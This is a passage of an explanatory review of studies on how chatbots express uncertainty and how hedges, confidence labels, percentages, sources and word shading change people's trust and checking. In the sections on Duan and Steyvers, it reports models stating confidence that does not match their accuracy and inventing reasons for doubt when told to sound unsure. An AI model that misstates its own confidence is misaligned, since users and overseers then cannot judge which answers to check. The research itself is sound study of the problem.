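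The match was close. The models' averages put the words in the same order as people do and gave similar numbers for most of them. The main exception was "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. (People themselves split over this word, some putting it near zero and others near 50%.)

The models also gave slightly higher numbers than people did. If "likely" and "unlikely" were symmetric around 50, their values would add up to 100. They add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, so the models' values for these two words were about five points higher on average. This difference is small compared with the differences among human readers.

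Petridis and colleagues also checked whether the models were consistent with themselves. They gave each model a number, asked for a fitting word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stands for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number, and the older GPT-4o's was within 7. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25, and four of the smaller models had larger errors than that.

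These results are for words in isolation. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same word a higher number when it was attached to a statement they judged true, and this effect was much larger in models than in people. So the agreement may be weaker in real answers.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They collected human readings of 115 expressions from earlier studies, averaging 336 ratings per expression. They then had models answer questions using such expressions, and calculated which probability for each expression would best predict whether the answers were right. On science exam questions, this was 36% for GPT-4o's "very likely", while people read the phrase as 85%. For "almost certain", the figures were 68% for GPT-4o and 92% for people, though for "sure" they matched almost exactly,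 at 84% and 83%.

Both studies included GPT-4o, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement. Petridis and colleagues asked what a phrase means, while Duan and colleagues measured how often the model is right when it uses the phrase. A student can know that "very likely" means about 90% and still say it about answers that are right half the time, because they misjudge their own knowledge.

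In two of Duan and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 expressed too little confidence in one answer and too much in another. It gave the same correct answer five times out of five to a question about how to make yourself sneeze, but when told to express uncertainty, it wrote that it was "not completely confident". On a medical question, its five answers disagreed with one another, yet it described itself as "fairly confident" in a hedged answer that was wrong.

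The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. GPT-4o's fitted value for "likely" was 0%, which probably reflects a handful of wrong answers rather than a consistent pattern. "Very likely" has the same value, 36%, as seven other phrases, including "because" and "typically", which suggests that there was too little data to tell them apart. The models were also given a list of uncertainty phrases and told to use them, so some hedges may not reflect any doubt. The comparison with humans is uneven too, because the human figures record how people *read* the phrases. Nobody measured how often people are right when they say "very likely", and people may well be overconfident too.

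A more robust finding is that the human readings, used as confidence scores, separated the models' right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school math problems, where its wrong answers tended to be worded slightly more confidently than its right ones (AUROC 0.41).

Models can be trained to choose better words for their uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) compared how confident three small open models sounded with how consistently they gave the same answer. A score of 1 means that wording and consistency match, and 0.5 means they are unrelated. The models scored 0.52 or 0.53 normally, and no more than 0.60 when asked to express uncertainty. The researchers then sampled ten answers to each of several thousand questions, added a phrase to each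 answer to show how well it agreed with the others, and trained the models on these answers. Scores rose to as much as 0.79, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points in the one model for which they tracked it. Because the training is based on consistency, a model that always makes the same mistake will learn to sound certain about it.

Eikema and colleagues used "very likely" for 80–90% and "certain" for anything higher, while the climate panel's "very likely" starts at 90%. A reader who knows the panel's scale would misread the retrained models' answers unless the range were printed beside the word, as in "very likely (80–90%)". A printed range doesn't correct a badly chosen word, though. If a system is right only 60% of the time when it writes "very likely (90–100%)", the range makes the overstatement more exact, but it also gives the developer a definite claim to test.

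A developer can also calculate a confidence score, find the band it falls in and print that band's word and range, so that the model doesn't choose the words. The tenant whose answer scored 68% would then read "likely (60–75%)", a label only as reliable as the score.

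## Hedged answers to medical questions

Although a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" gives no probability, it may still change what a reader does with the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* by asking 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions whose answers most laypeople wouldn't know.

### The search-engine experiment

One group of 104 people saw each question with an answer and links from a fictional AI search engine. A second group of 92 saw the same answers, but half began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", instead of "Yes" or "No". A third group of 94 saw answers, half of which began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The remaining 114 people saw no AI answers and weren't told about an AI system. Everyone could use other sources, including web search.

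The researchers collected the answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and barely edited them. They chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were right, and they picked which answers to hedge at random. This isolated the effect of the wording, but it also meant that a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was correct.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
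|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Reported a web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

(The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences among people and questions.)

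People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less, had less confidence in its answers and were right more often, by nine percentage points, than people who saw no hedges. With impersonal hedges, all three changes went the same way but were too small to rule out chance. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, the only significant difference was that people in the first-person group were less willing to use the system. The results therefore don't establish that systems should hedge in the first person.

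People's confidence in their own final answers was nearly the same in all four groups, although their accuracy ranged from 64% to 74%.

### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues also split the results by whether the AI was right. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who answers correctly when the AI is wrong has rejected its answer, so the study's accuracy figures can be converted into acceptance rates.

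| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-hedge group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 22 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 36 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 28 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31 |
| No-AI group (matched by coincidence) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 43 |

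A first-person hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 points and of right answers by 3, while an impersonal hedge lowered them by 15 and 12. The impersonal hedge had more effect on the answers it was attached to, but much of that effect was on right answers. The first-person group did better overall largely because it also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge. Perhaps reading "I'm not sure" a few times makes people warier of the whole system. This breakdown was exploratory, though, and the estimates are imprecise, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

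A hedge placed at random doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it can help only by getting people to check, and there are signs that it did. One participant wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google." In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, the figures were 27% and 19%, which is not a significant difference, but people spent about 24 seconds longer on the hedged answers.

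The hedges did not get people to open the AI's own sources more often. In the first-person group, people clicked a link slightly less often when the answer was hedged, but the difference was not significant. People's reports of their own checking are also unreliable. Depending on the group, they said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, but they clicked a link on only 31% to 35%. Some may have read only the titles in the list of links. The web searches are self-reported too, so the true increase in searching is uncertain.

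These acceptance rates give a rough idea of when a hedge is worth adding. Suppose a share p of the hedged answers is right. A first-person hedge costs 3.0 points of accuracy on those and gains 8.4 points on the rest, so it helps when

8.4 × (1 − p) > 3.0 × p,

or when p is below about 74%. For the impersonal hedge, the same calculation gives about 57%. A system that is usually right would therefore do harm by hedging everything.

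The people with no AI were right most often and finished fastest, at 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13 for the no-hedge group. This is mainly because the AI was wrong half the time. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, people using an unhedged AI would be right more often than people searching alone once the AI was right on more than about 75% of the questions. If the AI was right on 90%, people using it would be right 83% of the time, compared with 77% for people without it.

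### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A real system could place its hedges better than at random, because a model's internal probabilities carry some information about which answers are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much of that information reaches the reader. In the study, 301 Americans each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They judged either answers from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice exam questions or answers from a version of GPT-4o to trivia questions.

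In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 for both sets of exam answers and 0.78 for the trivia. People's estimates of whether the answers were right scored only 0.59 or 0.60, little better than chance. People also overestimated how often the models were right. For GPT-3.5, their estimates had an expected calibration error of about 0.29, and those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the topic showed no clear difference. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so accuracy was only 50% to 63%. This probably makes people look more overconfident than they would be with everyday questions.

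Steyvers and colleagues suspect that the explanations failed to show the models' uncertainty partly because the models were trained on people's ratings. Another reason may be that when a model writes its answer first, it then produces text that makes that answer look likely, much as people talk themselves into a choice they have already made. The study did not test either idea.

In the second experiment, the researchers had the model explain each answer in wording that was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The explanations came in three lengths, from a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" to a long justification (medians of 9 and 115 words for GPT-3.5). Each of 179 people saw a mixture. For all three models, people's estimates rose with the confidence of the wording. They also rose with length, so a hedge followed by a long justification may lose part of its effect.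 The extra text didn't help people judge the answers. Their estimates had an average AUROC of 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentences.

Telling a model to sound unsure can also make it invent reasons for doubt. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity afterward. Explaining this in the "not sure" style, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts stuck together, but it still concluded that they would have the same velocity.

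To see what matched wording would do, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence: "not sure" when it was low, "somewhat sure" when it was medium and "sure" when it was high. In these responses, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment. The evidence for better separation was very strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o (Bayes factors above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times more likely if there was a difference than if there was none) and moderate for PaLM 2 (6.5). Nobody in the study used a system that matched its wording to its confidence, although UC Irvine's (2025) summary of the research describes the wording people saw as linked to the model's confidence. People who used such a system might learn to take its hedges more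 seriously, which could make the improvement larger.

The people who judged the exam questions also had to answer them, and although matched wording improved their estimates, it did not make their answers more accurate. Across the exam experiments, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. As in Zhang and colleagues' census experiment, people had no better answer to replace a doubtful one.

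### Doubt about what the person meant

The medical and exam studies are about whether an answer is correct, but Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied doubt about what the person wants. In their task, a person sees a target pattern of four puzzle pieces and describes them one at a time to an AI, which has to find them among 24 similar ones. If the person asks for "the pink spiral" and there are two, the AI may choose the wrong one without either side noticing.

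The study's 210 British participants did not work with the AI themselves. They read recorded exchanges between another person and GPT-4.1, taking the point of view of the person giving the instructions. After each of the AI's moves, they chose whether to accept it, have it undone, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five presentations:

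| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 |
| Description plus hedges placed with the answer key | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 |
| Description plus hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10 |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 35 |

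People who read only the original messages could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The AI often just repeated the person's own vague description, which gave them no way to judge the move. The group that saw answer-key hedges did better, and more than half of that improvement came from the precise description, which people could compare with the target pattern.

The answer-key hedges worked better because the researchers attached them to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. They lowered acceptance of wrong moves by a further 21 points and of right moves by only 5. People with these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board. But no real system can hedge this way, since it would have to know which of its moves were wrong.

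To place hedges without the answer key, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 in a separate query how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. They then calculated the entropy of its reply,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability given to piece i. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of one piece and about 3.2 if it considers all 24 equally likely. A move received a hedge if H was above 1.34, which is a little less than an even split among four pieces would give. Of the 42 moves that this rule hedged, 29 were wrong. That is 69%, hardly better than choosing at random when 64% of the moves were wrong.

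These hedges mostly lowered acceptance without helping people tell right moves from wrong ones. People accepted 49% of right moves that carried a hedge, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description. For hedged wrong moves, the figures were 41% and 57%. People also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that the rule had missed (62%, compared with 56%), perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. The figures are consistent with that conclusion, but the overall difference from descriptions alone was not statistically significant.

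People can decline to accept a move in several ways, some of them useful. They gave a more specific instruction after 11% of the moves with descriptions alone, 17% with the answer-key hedges and nearly 19% with the model's own hedges. Requests to undo a move hardly changed. So when the doubt is about what the person meant, a hedge can work somewhat like a clarifying question by prompting the person to supply the missing detail. Because the exchanges were recordings, the study can't show whether the extra detail would have led the AI to the right piece.

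A model could also ask for clarification, but the three models to which Poelitz and colleagues replayed the instructions seldom did. GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of them, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Only GPT-5 asked noticeably more often where a question was needed, asking on 22% of the instructions that had led to a wrong move in the recordings and 11% of those that had led to a right one.

The models' uncertainty rose clearly when the instruction was vague, but it barely changed when the researchers kept the instruction and added look-alike pieces, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. The model often shifted probability to one wrong piece, with almost as much confidence, rather than spreading it over the similar pieces. No entropy threshold can catch such mistakes.

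### Why the results differ

Accuracy in the medical study rose from 64% to 73% with first-person hedges, so Poelitz and colleagues misread the study when they cite it as evidence that hedging lowers acceptance without improving accuracy. However, the medical and puzzle studies did find different effects from poorly placed hedges. Medical participants lost almost none of the right answers when first-person hedges were placed at random, while people in the puzzle study lost more than a third of the right moves that had nearly random hedges attached.

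The most likely explanation is that the medical participants could look things up. Someone who doubts a correct answer and then searches the web will often come back to it, so a misplaced hedge does little harm beyond wasting some time. In the puzzle study, people had to respond immediately, and asking the AI to verify a move counted as not accepting it. The puzzle figures therefore somewhat overstate the harm, because a person who asks about a correct move may well accept it a moment later.

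The number of possible answers also matters. In a yes/no question, someone who correctly doubts a "yes" knows that the answer is "no". With four options, someone who rejects a wrong answer and guesses among the other three is right only a third of the time. This is probably one reason the exam participants made no better decisions, even though the matched wording tracked errors much better than the medical hedges did. The puzzle study didn't require people to choose an alternative, and they did well simply by not accepting a wrong move.

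In all three studies, the AI was also wrong on 37% to 64% of the items, far more often than people would tolerate in a product. Rejecting an answer does little harm when it has an even chance of being wrong. If a system were right nine times out of ten, the same hedges would appear mostly on correct answers unless they tracked errors closely.

### What OpenAI tells its models

Hedges can make a system less pleasant to use. In the puzzle study, people rated the interaction's smoothness at 4.1 out of 5 with the original messages, when they accepted nearly everything, and at 3.3 with the answer-key hedges. A developer that judged its models only by user satisfaction would have reason to train the hedges out, so it matters whether the developer's rules call for them.

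The October 29, 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about under the value of honesty and transparency, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as separate rules in the February 2025 version. Both were guidelines, which context can override more easily than it can override the rule against lying. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, so the instructions to express doubt and to ask questions have probably survived in some form.

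A truthful hedge isn't always useful. In the puzzle study, people judged GPT-4.1's moves badly even when the hedges matched what the model had stated about its beliefs. A rule like this also leaves open how much doubt calls for a hedge. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An answer with a 75% chance of being right is a difficult case, because that is about the break-even point for a first-person hedge, based on the medical study's figures.

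The new Spec also has a subsection on context, which explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. Such evidence could reduce the need for questions. If the tenant mentioned last month that they had just renewed their contract, the system can answer "one month" without asking. But a memory can be out of date or about a different apartment, and the tenant can't see that the system guessed instead of asking. Adding "since you renewed your contract" to the answer would let the tenant catch the mistake.

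## Labels, percentages and sources compared in one chatbot experiment

Most of the experiments so far tested a single format, so they can't show how the formats compare. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several formats on the same questions. The researchers, from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, interviewed eight people about mock-ups in March 2025, surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May and ran an experiment with 5,151 in June.

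### One screenshot per person

Each participant in the experiment saw a screenshot of a phone on which someone had asked a chatbot a question. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons, or what dose of the drug labetalol treats high blood pressure. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one, which said to water the plant every day, gave the acceleration as 8 m/s² instead of 2, or started the drug at five times the proper dose. The answer came with one of six displays:

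| Display | What appeared with the answer |
|---|---|
| No indicator | Nothing |
| Label | "High" or "low" confidence below the answer, with a "Learn more" link |
| Bubble | The same information in a separate, more prominent chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% or 30% below the answer |
| Sources | Icons of the sources |
| Sources and wording | Icons, plus a phrase such as "Plant experts agree" or a warning that few sources give the same instructions |

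In the four displays that showed confidence, the researchers randomly paired high or low confidence with right and wrong answers. This made 60 screenshots, and about 86 people saw each one.

Participants looked at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how accurate the answer seemed, how much they would trust the chatbot, whether it gave them enough information to judge the answer, and their overall impression. Finally, the researchers told them whether the answer was right and asked again about trust and overall impression.

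### Small effects before the answer, none after

On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62, a gap of 0.15 points. Someone who took the percentages at face value would have rated an 85% answer 4.4 (85% of the way up the scale) and a 30% answer 2.2, a gap of 2.2 points. The 0.15 is an average over all four confidence displays, but the gap did not differ significantly between them, so there is no sign that exact figures influenced people more than the words "high" and "low" did.

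Correct answers scored 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, the same difference that the confidence level made, even though that level was chosen at random. Even the wrong answers scored closer to "mostly accurate" than to "partially accurate", so most participants evidently could not spot the errors. High confidence raised the ratings of wrong answers about as much as those of correct ones.

Because scores were paired with answers at random, about half the answers marked 85% were right, as were about half of those marked 30%. The experiment therefore can't show whether calibrated scores would help, the way accurate labels seemed to help the puzzle solvers in Fregosi and colleagues' study. But the pairing doesn't explain why the effect was so small, because each person saw only one answer and couldn't have learned that the scores were uninformative. A likelier reason is that participants had no decision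 to make and nothing at stake, and may have paid little attention to a line of small print.

The differences between displays were just as slight. Participants reported the most trust with labels and the least with percentages, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who saw a label would report more trust than one who saw a percentage about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Source icons also scored slightly higher than percentages (d = 0.16), but no display differed significantly in trust from showing no indicator. Moving the confidence label into a more prominent bubble worsened people's impression of the chatbot by 0.13 standard deviations, so placement may matter as much as the choice between a word and a number.

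We can't tell from these comparisons which display works best, because each average combines answers shown with high and low confidence. A display that people took seriously would raise trust in the high-confidence answers and lower it in the others, so its average might not change. Percentages may have come last because "30%" sounds worse than "low confidence". If so, that is an advantage, because an answer with a 30% chance of being right is probably wrong, and "low confidence" doesn't make that clear.

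Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between displays were no longer significant. They trusted chatbots that had been right 1.9 standard deviations more than those that had been wrong, about 15 times the gap between labels and percentages. This is expected, since a confidence score adds little once the person knows the truth. The displays can still be useful, because an overseer has to decide before knowing whether the answer is right.

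On average, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell most when the chatbot had expressed high confidence in the wrong answer. One interviewee, asked to imagine such an error, said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." Warren and colleagues conclude that chatbots might do better to err on the side of low confidence.

The experiment supports that advice only weakly. People who saw high confidence began with more trust, so their trust would fall further even if everyone ended up at the same level. The dot experiment of Li and Steyvers is better evidence that confident mistakes damage trust, because it followed people over many trials. Understating confidence also has drawbacks, as Li and colleagues found in the city-photo experiments.

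Participants trusted the medical answers least, and Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence displays have less effect on such high-stakes questions. However, the effect of high versus low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics. The experiment also used only one question per topic, and only the medical answers told the user to consult a professional. That advice works like a hedge, and it appeared with both high and low displayed confidence.

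### Four readings of "85% confident"

The interviews may partly explain the weak response to percentages. The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, used AI at least weekly. They looked at mock-ups of a conversation about a drug's side effects, and some mock-ups showed the same 85% and 30% figures. All eight thought it would help to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview.

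| Reading of "85% confident" | Likely effect on checking |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Check if a mistake would be costly |
| 85% of the answer is right | Look for the wrong part, or accept the answer as good enough |
| The answer is 85% faithful to its source | Ask whether the source is good |
| The system has already checked the answer | Don't check |

Only the first reading matches what a calibrated score means, and it lets a person judge whether a check is worth the time. If a check takes five minutes and always exposes a mistake, then at 85% confidence it is worth making when acting on a wrong answer would waste more than about 33 minutes (5 / 0.15). At 30% confidence, the threshold drops to about 7 minutes (5 / 0.70).

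Under the second reading, a long answer at 85% almost certainly contains an error, so a careful person would check every line. A less careful person might accept the answer as "mostly right", even though the one wrong line could be the dose. This reading makes no sense for an answer such as "two months", which can't be 85% right. The experiment's accuracy question still fits this reading better than the first, because its options included "partially accurate" and "mostly accurate" but none that meant "probably right, but possibly completely wrong".

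People with the third reading take the score as a measure of how closely the answer matches its source. One interviewee thought 100% would mean the answer was completely accurate to what the source said. People who read the score this way still have a reason to check the source, because an answer can perfectly reproduce an outdated web page, but they may not bother if the source's name looks respectable.

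The fourth reading is the most dangerous, because it turns a warning into a reason not to check. One interviewee said of a very confident chatbot, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another planned to use confidence in the way designers intend, to decide "how much research I should put in myself". The same 85% could therefore send one person to a second source and keep another away from it. (That is a prediction from what people said. Nobody measured how much checking went with each reading.)

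Printing a range beside a word, as Budescu and colleagues recommend, would not solve this problem, because readers would know how large the number is but not what it measures. A sentence such as "There is an 85% chance that this answer is correct, and nobody has checked it" would rule out all the wrong readings, though it would take up more space. Interviewees also wanted to know how the system had arrived at its score.

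### The format people prefer

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, though some found a label sufficient for simple questions. Yet participants in the experiment who saw percentages trusted the chatbot least. The two studies measured different things. Interviewees compared the designs side by side, while each participant in the experiment saw one display and rated the chatbot, not the display.

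A person can prefer percentages yet trust a chatbot less because of them. One interviewee wanted a percentage for health questions, but said that for their own health they would want it to be 100%. Such a person would welcome seeing "85%" but trust the answer less because of it. The label "high confidence" would not show them how far the answer fell short of 100%.

A designer would choose percentages based on the interviews, but labels or source icons based on the trust ratings. Neither measure shows that people would accept more right answers or reject more wrong ones, so the most effective format could be one that people neither like nor find reassuring.

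### Sources that nobody opens

The interviewees saw sources as proof they could inspect, and many thought a confidence score needed sources to back it up. But links can also lead people to trust an answer without checking it. One interviewee said a link made it seem as if the chatbot had really done research.

Participants in the experiment could not open the sources because the icons were part of a picture. Their ratings therefore measure the effect of appearing to have sources, and that appearance can mislead. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a study of 4,927 people representative of American adults, found that reference links raised trust in AI search answers, and that invalid or made-up links raised it as much as valid ones. Coloring the text to show the AI's confidence lowered trust, even when some of the color marked passages the AI was sure of. The coloring also led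 people to click less and spend less time on the results, so the drop in trust did not lead to more checking.

Working links to sources can improve decisions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered eight factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. They accepted fewer of its wrong answers when it listed sources, but they opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, according to *Show me the evidence* by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026). Participants in that later study looked at evidence far more often when it was on the same screen.

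### How people say they check, and what they do

In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39 of the 1,000 respondents said they never verified a chatbot's answers and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, reviewing the sources the AI gave and checking what other people had said online. Asking the AI for its confidence and comparing several chatbots were among the least common.

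For health questions, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure. But asking a chatbot how confident it is takes effort and doesn't verify the answer. A score that appears automatically takes no effort to get and can suggest which answers to look up. Since few people will ask for scores, the survey supports showing them by default.

People seem to check AI answers less often than they say they do. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, who clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Many of those searches were probably too trivial to check. But in *Analyzing the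 Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, and even those they clicked only about 12% of the time.

Checking also seems to be a habit more than a response to the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, logged the browsing of 199 people who answered six questions with a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. On all six questions, 82 people visited websites other than AI tools, and 63 did so on none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. (Pyae found no link between trust and checking, perhaps because that survey relied on people's own reports and used a single question for each.)

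The chatbot in that experiment gave no sign of its confidence, so people had little basis for choosing which answers to check. A confidence score would help only if it led the 82 people to skip some checks and the 63 to make some. A 0.15-point shift in perceived accuracy doesn't show whether a score would do either.

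## Marking the doubtful words or steps

When only one claim in a long answer is doubtful, flagging it could save a person most of the checking that a score for the whole answer might prompt.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested two kinds of flag against a single score and against no sign of doubt. The 192 American participants, nearly all graduates and none working in medicine, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether spironolactone is an FDA-approved drug for acne. As in Kim and colleagues' hedging experiment, the AI answered four of the eight questions correctly, and participants could open its links or search the web before deciding.

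### One answer, three displays

All participants read the same text, which GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. A quarter of them saw only the text. The others also saw the model's uncertainty as a number, with higher numbers meaning more doubt.

| Display | Source of the scores | What people saw |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | The model's own estimate, from 0% to 100% | A red bar and a percentage below the answer |
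| Steps | The model's own estimate for each argument in the answer | A diagram of linked boxes, each with a score |
| Words | The probability the model gave each word as it wrote | Red shading, darker for less probable words |

To mark doubtful steps, the researchers had the model divide its answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, and score each one. They then adjusted the scores with an existing method, and a diagram showed how the arguments contributed to the central claim's uncertainty.

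The word scores took more arithmetic, because a model writes in fragments that may be shorter than a word. For a word made of n fragments with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the displayed uncertainty was

1 − exp((ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

If a word has three fragments with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the exponential of their mean log probability is 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is 29%. People could hover over the word to see this figure and use a slider to hide marks below a chosen level.

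### More acceptance, fewer checks

| | No scores | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Accepted right answers | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI significantly more often than people who saw no scores. They accepted both right and wrong answers about six points more often, so the benefit and the harm cancelled out. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the four groups.

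The step scores did not change agreement, but they reduced checking. People clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no scores, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also more likely to say they had based their decision on the AI's answer (74.3% against 67.5%), although they were less confident their decision was right. The other two displays did not significantly reduce checking.

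Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself. It listed arguments for and against the answer and gave each a number. Reading it can feel like weighing the evidence, but the model that wrote the answer also produced the arguments and numbers. One participant didn't verify the answer because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information". The researchers also argue that the diagram raised people's confidence in the AI. That is doubtful because the claim rests on an exploratory analysis, while their main analysis found no significant differences, and confidence in the AI was lowest in the group that saw the diagram.

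Web searches may have dropped partly because people skipped checks they didn't need. With step scores, the share of questions on which people searched fell from 26.5% to 14.8% when the AI was right, but only from 33.2% to 31.6% when it was wrong. Link clicks, however, fell in both cases, and fell more when the AI was wrong. Accuracy did not visibly suffer, perhaps because the links were poor. Some were broken or irrelevant, and people who clicked them gained little. With good sources, the drop in clicks could do more harm to accuracy.

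The shading probably raised acceptance because much of a wrong answer can be left unshaded. The probability of each word depends on the words before it. Once the model has written that spironolactone is an approved acne drug, the words explaining why regulators approved it get high probabilities, even though no such approval exists. A reader who takes red as a warning may assume that unshaded words are correct. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly describe the shading as giving "local reassurance". Some participants found that it guided their attention, while others called it visual noise.

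The failure of the whole-answer score is more surprising, because the score was informative. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, and three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever the score was above 50% would have got five of these seven questions right without checking anything. Yet people who saw the scores accepted wrong answers about as often as people who didn't. Some said they didn't understand where the score came from, and one described 50% as the point where "I had to really dig to try and fact check the response." On a yes-or-no question, 87% uncertainty should mean that the opposite answer is probably right, but people may have read it only as advice to be careful.

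These results can't show that the level of detail caused the differences. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the scores, and the diagram added a second version of the argument. The diagram alone, without scores, might have led people to click fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that the differences are realistic because each level of detail needs its own method, and they checked that the displays didn't obviously contradict one another. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of three products, but a weak test of whether finer detail is better or worse.

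### An improbable word is not a likely error

Suppose the system tells the tenant, "You must give two months' notice." It may have given "must" a probability of 40%, "should" 35% and "need to" 25%. "Must" would then appear as 60% uncertain, though any of the three would have been acceptable. If most contracts in its training data required two months, the system might give "two" a probability of 95%. That word would have almost no shading, even though it is the only one that could cost the tenant a month's rent if it were wrong.

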